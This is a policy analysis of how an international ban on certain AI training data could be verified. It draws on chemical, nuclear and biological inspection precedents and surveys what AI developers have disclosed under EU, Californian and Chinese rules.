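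The two sides could also give the job to a neutral body, which would see the data and report only whether the developer had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this would avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the body to stay honest and keep out spies. UNSCOM was supposed to be such a body, but it failed to keep out spies. A program could replace the inspectors and would be easier to examine than their loyalties, but someone has to build the machine it runs on. Each side will distrust a machine supplied by the other, since the verifier could hide a transmitter in it and the developer could make it always answer "pass".

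There is a similar dispute over whether the developer may read the checking program before running it. A developer won't run a rival's secret program beside its data, and the LiteLLM attack is a good reason not to. But if the developer can read the program in advance, it can rewrite the banned material until the program no longer detects it.

A sealed record of the training data lets the developer's engineers search the verifier's checking program for hidden functions before they run it, without giving them a chance to change the data. The developer commits to the data before training, and the verifier shows the developer the program only afterwards. The record covers only the data that the developer declared. To find a secret training run elsewhere, a state would have to rely on its own spies and satellites or ask for access to other data centres, where the weights are.

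## How did chemical, nuclear and biological inspections protect industrial secrets?

Chemical, nuclear and drug companies have faced demands to let foreign inspectors into plants where they keep valuable secrets. The chemical and nuclear industries accepted inspections after long negotiations over what the inspectors could see. The American drug industry opposed the routine visits proposed for its plants, and the talks on them collapsed in 2001.

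### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary chemical plants because many weapons ingredients also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. Companies feared that inspectors would learn the temperatures, catalysts and yields that made their process cheaper than a competitor's.

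During the negotiations, governments rehearsed inspections at chemical plants and military sites in their own countries. Britain's rehearsals at secret military sites helped persuade negotiators that a host could hide unrelated secrets and still prove its innocence, through procedures called managed access. The American chemical industry helped develop the rules (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*).

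A country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. The treaty's Verification Annex allows the host to remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers during the inspection. The host may let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to enter instead of opening all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

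The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets separate rules for what inspectors learn. Inspectors may request only the information they need, may not record unrelated information they come across, and may report only facts relevant to compliance. Sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. The host government gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee is cleared to see its confidential information. Employees may not disclose that information even after they leave the OPCW, and their individual secrecy agreements remain in force for five years after that.

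The annex offers less help after a leak. The OPCW's Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity, but the organisation itself is not liable. The annex also gives its rights to governments, so a company depends on its government to mark information as confidential. However, the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) requires officials to consider the damage that disclosure could do to a commercial firm when they decide how sensitive a document is.

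Congress gave American companies more protection in the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company can sue the US government for damages if an inspector takes or reveals its secrets. Once the company presents enough evidence to make its claim credible, the government has to disprove it. That burden on the government helps because a company can rarely prove how a competitor learned something.

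The Senate also insisted that samples collected in the United States stay there for analysis. That protects American companies, but if a country suspected of cheating copied the rule, the evidence against it would never reach a foreign laboratory.

The OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year in the late 2010s, so companies seem able to tolerate routine visits. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the strictest managed-access rules have been tried only in rehearsals. Nobody knows whether covering equipment and choosing rooms at random would satisfy a suspicious rival.

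### Centrifuge halls

An enrichment plant raises the share of the type of uranium that splits easily. Many plants use gas centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Pipes connect the centrifuges into groups called cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can make material for bombs if its pipes are rearranged, so inspectors want to see the pipes. Operators feared that inspectors would also see how the centrifuges worked, and that this knowledge could help commercial competitors and countries that wanted a bomb.

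The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries are not using them for weapons. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They could work outside the enrichment hall, but from there they could not rule out that the plant was enriching uranium to a higher level.

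In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia started the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. Using released government papers, Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands struggled to agree on a common position, even though they ran a joint enrichment business. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the enrichment plant at Almelo.

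In an American paper for the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and rules for a planned plant in Ohio. They judged 84 workable and reduced these to ten candidate strategies. One idea they considered was to keep the inspector out of the sensitive area altogether. Plant staff would carry the IAEA's sealed instrument to the machines, take the measurements and bring it back. Gordon and colleagues thought this might not be workable, because the inspector would need proof that the staff had used the instrument correctly and in the right place.

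Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access after two and a half years. Inspectors may enter the cascade hall a limited number of times a year, and the operator doesn't know when they will come. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) puts the usual number at 4 to 14 visits a year. The IAEA typically asks to enter within two hours of notifying the national authorities.

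Inside, the inspectors compare the pipes with reference photographs, measure radiation and wipe surfaces to check for traces of highly enriched uranium. The photographs stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. The inspectors do not need to see the rotors or bearings, which normally sit inside a casing.

The arrangement relies on timing, because in two hours an operator can cover a sensitive part or lock away a document but would struggle to rebuild a cascade and clean up every trace of bomb material.

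The IAEA gave up some evidence to protect operators' secrets. Its own criteria call for samples from inside the cascade hall, but according to Durst and colleagues, operators seldom allow this. They generally don't allow video cameras there either. New instruments can also put secrets at risk. For example, a laser scanner that the IAEA uses to record a plant's layout in three dimensions also captures fine details of the design, so the images need tight control.

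### Brazil's panels

In April 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see many of the centrifuge parts at a new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (MercoPress, 2004) reports Brazil's claim that the technology had taken twenty years of research and cost $1 billion. The centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a valuable commercial advantage. *Brazil as Litmus Test* (Squassoni and Fite) reports that Brazil feared two hours would not be enough time to cover the secret parts before an inspection.

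The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure" that Brazil could not divert the technology, according to a spokeswoman quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Brazil's secrecy also made others suspicious. The country had run a secret nuclear weapons programme until about 1990, and there were rumours that the panels around the centrifuges hid a design that came from Germany or Pakistan. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* objects that the IAEA has long experience of protecting commercial secrets. Outsiders could not judge what the secret was worth because they didn't know how efficient the centrifuges were.

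In October Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other parts hidden behind panels. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle in November. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agreement would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

Under the apparent terms that Squassoni and Fite describe, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first of the plant's four sections but had to redesign the casings for the others. The terms also gave the IAEA extra monitoring where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

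A better casing avoids much of the argument, because the operator no longer has to hide anything when inspectors arrive. Durst and colleagues similarly advise designing enrichment plants so that inspectors who come at short notice can walk through without seeing secret technology.

### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. Dando notes in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* that their mandate required them to protect sensitive commercial information. Under the draft, countries would declare facilities that could make either medicines or weapons, and accept investigations of suspected cheating and some routine visits.

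Drug companies worried about losing bacterial strains as well as designs. A single strain can represent a large part of a company's investment, and someone who takes a few cells can grow more. A note printed with the article by Klotz and colleagues cites a 1999 bill in Congress, which warned that losing a strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, also feared that a visit would damage an innocent company's reputation, according to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*.

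In 1994 the State Department coordinated a visit to a Pfizer plant and handled it poorly, which made the industry warier of foreign inspectors.

In the article by Klotz and colleagues, written jointly by members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, both groups supported declarations, investigations of suspected violations and managed access. They also wanted American law to let the manager of each private site decide what visitors could see. For IAEA visits, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) instead has a host team manage access. PhRMA and the scientists disagreed about visits to sites that nobody had accused of a violation. The scientists considered these visits essential, while the industry thought their value did not justify the risk to its secrets and reputation.

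On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and said no changes could save it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) argues that drug companies have too many kinds of secrets to cover them all. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market the company expects, and the layout of ordinary equipment can reveal how it works so efficiently. However much a company covered, inspectors might still infer its secrets from what they saw. Covering a lot would also attract suspicion, as it later did at Resende.

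Critics thought the United States was exaggerating. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, argue that several American concerns had no basis in the draft text. The draft's managed-access rules were also nearly identical to those in the chemical treaty, which the United States had already accepted. Mahley answers that the chemical model does not suit biology. A limited number of recognisable plants make the important chemical ingredients, but the United States alone has thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of biological facilities that could matter.

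*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the American concern about proprietary information as a lesson for AI agreements. It expects countries that see greater risks to accept more transparency. That seems right, but commercial secrecy was only one of Mahley's reasons. He also said that the draft endangered American work on defences against biological weapons, and that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful information. A government that expects inspections to produce nothing useful has little reason to risk its companies' secrets.

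Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the protocol talks would have reached an impasse even if the United States had not withdrawn, because some countries had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Mahley quotes a delegation that wanted to delete the references to commercial secrets because only a few advanced countries cared about them.

### Have inspectors leaked company secrets?

Public evidence on how well these inspections protected industrial secrets is poor. A company that loses a secret may never find out how, and if it does, it has reasons to keep quiet, since publicity could attract more competitors to the secret and worry customers. The OPCW's Director-General must investigate suspected breaches, but the details may be confidential. A lack of public complaints would therefore be only weak evidence that the rules work.

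Two well-known security incidents at the OPCW involved politics rather than business. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked. An OPCW inquiry found that two former staff members had broken the confidentiality rules. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An inspectorate that kept copies of training data would be a similar target.

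An insider committed the most damaging known theft of centrifuge designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor to the European enrichment business that ran Almelo. He took designs back to Pakistan for its nuclear programme and later admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The thefts from Google and Mercor also involved an employee and a supplier, respectively. Inspectors may simply have had fewer chances to steal, because their visits are short and supervised.

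### What can a developer cover?

Brazil could cover its bearings because the IAEA was checking the uranium, and inspectors could look for traces of bomb material in the pipes and on surfaces without seeing the bearings. But a ban on certain training data concerns the data itself. If a developer hides its files, an inspector can test only the finished model, and test scores give little information about what the model learned from.

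Other parts of the data pipeline are more like Brazil's bearings. An inspector looking for attack code doesn't need to see the data mixture, suppliers' prices or the instructions for rewriting mathematics textbooks, so the developer can hide them. The filter for attack code is harder to hide because it is useful evidence as well as a trade secret.

Some proposals would let inspectors see much more. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest interviewing developers' staff, auditing documents and training transcripts, and possibly reviewing code. They acknowledge that countries may find on-site inspections intrusive. A general review of a developer's code could expose industrial secrets, somewhat as handing over the drawings of Brazil's centrifuges would.

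Of these cases, biological inspection is probably the closest to inspecting training data. A bacterial strain, like a file, can be both the secret and the thing an inspector needs to test, and a thief can copy it. Ordinary details also reveal a lot in both industries. An inspector can estimate a data mixture from a few hundred documents, much as Mahley feared a visitor could estimate a company's market from its production capacity.

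Training data is easier to inspect than biological laboratories for two reasons. First, a developer can seal a record of its files before training, but a drug company cannot do this with a tank of bacteria. Second, far fewer companies train the largest models than run biological laboratories, although this advantage shrinks if a ban also covers fine-tuning, which many more companies can afford.

The table shows how well the older methods of protecting secrets would suit training data.

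| Method | Does it carry over to training data? |
|---|---|
| Covering equipment | Only for parts of the pipeline that have nothing to do with the ban |
| Yes-or-no analysis | Yes, if a program can recognise the banned material |
| Random selection | Yes, and it works better than with buildings |
| Measurements by the host's staff | Yes, if the inspector can trust the computer |
| Storage on site under two seals | Yes for samples and notes, but not for what an inspector can memorise |
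| Surprise visits | Less useful for declared data, since a sealed record reveals later changes |
| Secrecy agreements | Yes, but they are weak against a rival state's inspectors |
| Compensation for leaks | Yes, if a government agrees to pay |

The limits on chemical analysis are the best precedent for an automated check of training data. OPCW inspectors can run their portable analyser in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches, so the company's other products stay hidden. This works because a given chemical has the same structure wherever it is made.

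Attack code has no such fixed structure, so the program would have to classify it by meaning and would sometimes make mistakes. A ban on listed pathogen sequences would be closer to the chemical case because a program can compare sequences letter by letter, though it could still miss a disguised one.

Letting the host's staff take the measurements also makes more sense for data than it did for centrifuges in 1981, when the inspector had no easy way to know where the staff had held the instrument. A data inspector can use the sealed record to confirm that a checking program read the right files, but still has to trust the computer that ran the program.

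Random selection works better with files than with buildings because inspectors can check far more files. If one of a site's 20 buildings hides banned work and inspectors may enter five, they have a one-in-four chance of choosing it, and the host may have emptied it before they arrive. With training data, inspectors can read thousands of documents, and the sealed record stops the developer from swapping any of them.

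The rules on what inspectors take away would protect training data less well. An IAEA inspector can leave photographs of a centrifuge hall in a sealed container, but an inspector who reads a one-page description of a data mixture can remember it. A secrecy agreement that lasts five years after the inspector leaves the job would probably outlast the commercial value of most data recipes, but it would do little to restrain a rival state's inspector. A law like the American one on chemical inspections could only compensate the developer after a leak.

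## What disclosure have AI developers and governments accepted so far?

Companies often fight a disclosure rule while legislators debate it, then comply once it takes effect. Their behavior afterwards is therefore a better guide than their lobbying to what a custody regime could require. American and Chinese developers now publish summaries of their training data, and Chinese developers also file reports on it with their government. A few American developers have published closely guarded figures or let chosen outsiders examine internal evidence. But the largest developers still refuse to list the websites they use.

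The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, rated 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed the questions and added companies, including the index's first Chinese ones.

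### Short answers to California

California's AB 2013, the law xAI is fighting in court, has required a public summary on 12 topics since January 2026. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers them in fewer than 300 words. It lists public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and says that OpenAI processes the data with "a variety of techniques". It names no dataset, website or supplier. According to the summary, OpenAI first used its datasets in 2021. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that date presumably applies only to systems the law covers.

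Anthropic's document is longer and covers the topics one by one. *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a comparison of the two documents by the law firm Goodwin, notes that Anthropic at least says it collects web pages with a general-purpose crawler. Anthropic doesn't identify any datasets either.

Some answers in Anthropic's training data disclosure are hard to take seriously. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, by Johnston, quotes its estimate of "billions of tokens". The Allen Institute used about 6 trillion for Olmo 3, so Anthropic's figure is probably too low by a factor of a thousand or more. The disclosure also refers readers to each model's system card for the dates of data collection, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston suspects that a chatbot wrote the whole document, but thinks it may be better than those from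 OpenAI and xAI.

xAI's summary names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. It is less clear when Google complied. Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* reports that Google had posted its document by January 1, while Goodwin wrote two weeks later that developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic had published nothing. xAI had posted a summary by then, so Goodwin's count was evidently incomplete.

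The law also requires the wrong information for checking a data ban. Johnston points out that developers must disclose when they first used a dataset, but not whether it includes information on biological weapons or how they filtered that information out. A verifier could therefore read a complete and honest summary and still learn nothing about the banned material.

OpenAI has opposed a more specific duty to tell copyright owners whether their works are in a training set. Its copyright counsel told California legislators in December 2025 that they shouldn't impose this duty on developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Answering an owner would take only a search and a yes or no, so it would reveal almost nothing about the data recipe, but a yes could give the owner grounds to sue.

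### What the threat of fines changed in Europe

The EU AI Act requires a public summary of training data, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most crawled content, which for a large company means the top 10% of domains. They do not have to disclose the data mixture or the filter programs.

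The duty applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. During that year the largest developers mostly ignored the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the third generation of Mistral models without a meaningful summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed the five summaries available by March, which came mainly from open-source developers and included none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

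OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before fines became possible and more than seven months after the model came out. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries on August 7. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models still missing one. Some of the growth comes from new models and from better searching, since the summaries are hard to find. But it seems clear that the prospect of fines led companies to publish summaries when the legal duty alone had not.

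The form also led OpenAI to disclose more than California's list of topics did. The table compares OpenAI's California summary with its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Subject | California summary | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages |
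| OpenAI's own crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot |
| Period of collection | From about 2018 | Crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Websites | None named | Categories, such as legal resources and community sites |
| Synthetic data | Used | Made with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models |
| Users' data | Used, with an opt-out | Chats from ChatGPT and Codex, with an opt-out |

Developers tend to answer specific questions on the form specifically, except when the answer would be a list of sources. OpenAI entered categories of website where the form calls for domain names. As of August, AIAL had found no provider that named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but left out the version, which is needed to tell which pages the developer had.

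Other answers are so general that different companies can give the same one. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* says the company worked with third parties to get data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra uses the same phrase. The size bands don't help a competitor much either. The top band, for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion weights.

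AIAL grades the summaries from A+ to F. Small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative get mostly As. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI get Cs for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues, who also run AIAL's assessments, argue that large companies could easily do as well as small teams. They surely could, but the comparison is weak evidence of what large companies would lose by doing so, because a developer that already gives its data away reveals no secrets by describing it.

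Chinese companies have also started to file. In early August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer AIAL knew to have a summary. AIAL's list now includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, with grades from C+ to D, much like those of the American companies. It shows no summary for Moonshot or Alibaba. The filings give little detail, but Chinese developers made them because they were required to by a foreign government that controls access to a large market and is not China's main rival.

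The summaries cover only what the public may see. The Act also entitles the EU's AI Office to fuller documentation in confidence, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes what that documentation should contain. The code's transparency chapter includes a form on which developers state where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. The other two chapters cover copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies.

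By signing the code, the American companies agreed in principle to let a friendly foreign regulator read descriptions of their data curation that they withhold from the public. Meta and xAI have published summaries anyway, because the law requires them even from companies that don't sign.

Compliance is still poor, and AIAL cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating the summaries. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

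### What Chinese developers file at home

China requires its developers to disclose much more, but mostly in private. Under rules from August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the registration. Inspectors can require the company to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and its labelling rules. They must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

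A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the company should check before it files.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sample of each source | Do not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| Reading by people | At least 4,000 items drawn at random from all the training data, of which 96% must pass |
| Keywords and classifiers | A sample of at least 10% of the training data, of which 98% must pass |

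The company must also hold a licence for each open dataset, collection records for pages it gathered itself and a contract for data it bought. Together these papers resemble the first part of a custody record. A national standard that largely follows the document took effect in November 2025.

For a developer with 10 trillion tokens, the third check means running a program over about 1 trillion of them. Chinese companies evidently find this tolerable, since the regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, although they had little choice if they wanted to operate in China.

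These checks would be too weak to enforce a strict data ban. A sample of 4,000 items passes with up to 160 failures. If 1% of the training data were attack code, the readers would expect to find about 40 examples, and the dataset would still pass. The standard is mainly meant to stop chatbots from producing content the state forbids, which may be possible even if the training data contains a small amount of forbidden text.

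The regulator doesn't normally read the data either. A company may carry out the checks itself or hire someone else to do them, and then submits a report with its keyword list and test questions. In terms of the five access levels, the company runs the automated check and the supervised reading on itself, and the state sees the results. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

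Chinese developers probably disclose more to their own government than American developers do to theirs. As of January 2026, no federal rule required American companies to make similar disclosures. An October 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but not the contents of their training data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Government scientists have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, but testing a model is different from inspecting its training data.

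American regulators can still investigate a particular company. In July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI describe the data used to train its models and how it obtained that data. A Chinese developer has to prepare its answers before launching a service, while an American one can wait until a regulator asks.

### A number that rivals published

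In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and developers usually keep it secret. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the disclosure "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to stop at each limit until they can monitor their models well enough to go further.

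The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that further transformative abilities will appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

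OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Using these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

Competitors learned about OpenAI's strategy as well as its speed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come almost entirely from the later stages of training, though a change of tokenizer between the two models may distort the comparison.

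Twelve days later Anthropic published its own curve in response. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and notes that labs rarely share this kind of data. So a company might publish a sensitive number without a law or court order requiring it, and its rival might follow within two weeks, if both see a common purpose in doing so.

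However, the two curves are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the one that divides it into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.77 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,600 has a loss of 0.63. The second model would appear to have passed Pachocki's window, while the first would appear not to have reached it.

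Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but the companies would also have to use the same test text. OpenAI's test text is private code, so outsiders cannot run their own models on it and have to trust OpenAI's figures.

This disclosure also revealed little about training data. A loss score measures how good a model is, and two companies with completely different data could have the same one. Kaplan adds that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which Moonshot found some of its hacking material. The exchange is evidence that developers will reveal their progress to each other, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal what they trained on.

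### Outsiders whom the developer invites

Anthropic has gone further with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to a large amount of confidential evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

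These terms are close to what a verifier of training data would need, since the evaluator saw confidential information and the public learned its conclusions. But the evaluation covered research speed rather than training data, and Anthropic chose the evaluator. A developer can share more freely with an evaluator it invited, particularly when it has final say over what is published.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to make outside access routine by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company. They would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. The paper does not specify whether that includes the training data. If it does, this would be the first standing arrangement at a leading commercial developer for outsiders to read training data under supervision.

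OpenAI's relations with METR led to a dispute in the same month. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it.

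Both sides could be describing the same conversations. An employee who works with an evaluator has to decide every day what to disclose, and the company may later disagree. Inspectors of training data would need engineers to explain the files, and after this case an engineer might want written permission before answering.

Governments have so far asked for little more than developers offer. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. A company can therefore refuse a test it considers inappropriate without breaking its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

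### Has a rival state ever looked?

No government is publicly known to have inspected training data held by a developer in a rival state. The closest examples involve ordinary software. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to show Chinese officials the source code of Windows, and in 2015 IBM let Chinese officials read some of its code in a secure room. Chinese companies have done the same abroad. From 2010 Huawei, which makes telephone network equipment, paid for a centre in England where engineers with British security clearances examined its code.

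In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could not be confident that the code those engineers had read was the code running in British networks. A data inspector could face a similar problem in confirming that the data a developer provides is the data it used for training.

All three companies accepted supervised reading because they wanted to sell to the country that asked for it. The leading American and Chinese developers have no such incentive to open their data to each other's governments. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the Chinese government cannot make inspection a condition of sale. The United States has more to offer Chinese developers, including customers and advanced chips, but it has not asked for their training data in return.

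The table sorts the record by access level. A dash means that there is no clear example.

| Access level | Accepted | Resisted | Never tried, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Types of source and rough sizes, from American and Chinese developers under EU law | Lists of crawled websites; telling copyright owners whether their works are included | A summary written to check a ban on particular data |
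| Sealed record | – | – | Commitments to all the data for a leading commercial model, made before training |
| Automated check | Chinese developers' checks on their own data, reported to their own regulator | – | A program agreed with a foreign verifier |
| Supervised reading | Opponents' lawyers and experts, under court order; METR's review at Anthropic, which concerned research speed | Publication of most of the key evidence METR saw | Inspection by a rival state |
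| Full copy | Open developers such as the Allen Institute, which publish their data | Release by leading commercial developers, except under court order | A copy held by an international inspectorate |

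## What could a custody regime demand at a price the parties would pay?

Developers already accept some scrutiny of their training data in their own countries, but no rival state is known to have read any. The risks to the developer therefore depend on who inspects the data as well as what they see. The table compares a regulator in the developer's own country with an inspector from a rival state. Each cell gives the largest of four risks (exposed trade secrets, copyright claims, violations of privacy and data-export law, and espionage) and what would reduce it.

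| Access level | Home regulator | Rival state's inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Copyright. Naming kinds of source instead of websites lowers it, and so does licensing the works | Copyright again, because everyone reads the same summary. The same remedies apply |
| Sealed record | Copyright, because the record preserves evidence. A bar on using it in private suits lowers it | Data-export law, because China may require approval even for hashes. A treaty could give that approval in advance |
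| Automated check | Trade secrets, because repeated questions reveal the mixture. A short list of agreed questions lowers it | Espionage, because the program may do more than it should. An isolated machine that both sides have examined lowers it |
| Supervised reading | Privacy, because samples may include users' chats. Reading only code and technical text lowers it | Espionage, because readers remember what they see and the developer's courts can't easily punish them. A small sample on a separate machine lowers it |
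| Full copy | Trade secrets, because one break-in exposes every expert task. Keeping the copy on the developer's premises lowers it | Espionage, because a leak is permanent. Only a custodian whom both sides trust would lower it much |

These rankings are judgements, and some developers would disagree with them. For example, a developer that has licensed all its books has little to fear from copyright owners, and one that gives away its models has less to lose to spies.

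Copyright matters most at the levels of access that reveal the least data, because a single line naming a pirate library can start a lawsuit. Showing more of the data to a home regulator adds less risk than one might expect, since officials must keep trade secrets confidential. If the inspector works for a rival state, each step down the table gives that state's intelligence service more to use.

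### How many documents would inspectors have to read?

Inspectors can read only a sample of the training data. Suppose a share f of the documents is banned. The chance that one random document is clean is 1 − f, and the chance that n documents are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one banned document, the inspectors need to bring that second number down to 5%, which takes

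n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

documents. When f is small, this is about 3 divided by f. The table applies the formula to a collection of 10 billion documents. It assumes that a reader spends two minutes on each document and never misses a banned one.

| Banned share | Banned documents in the collection | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
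| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 3 million | 100,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 300 million | 10 million hours |

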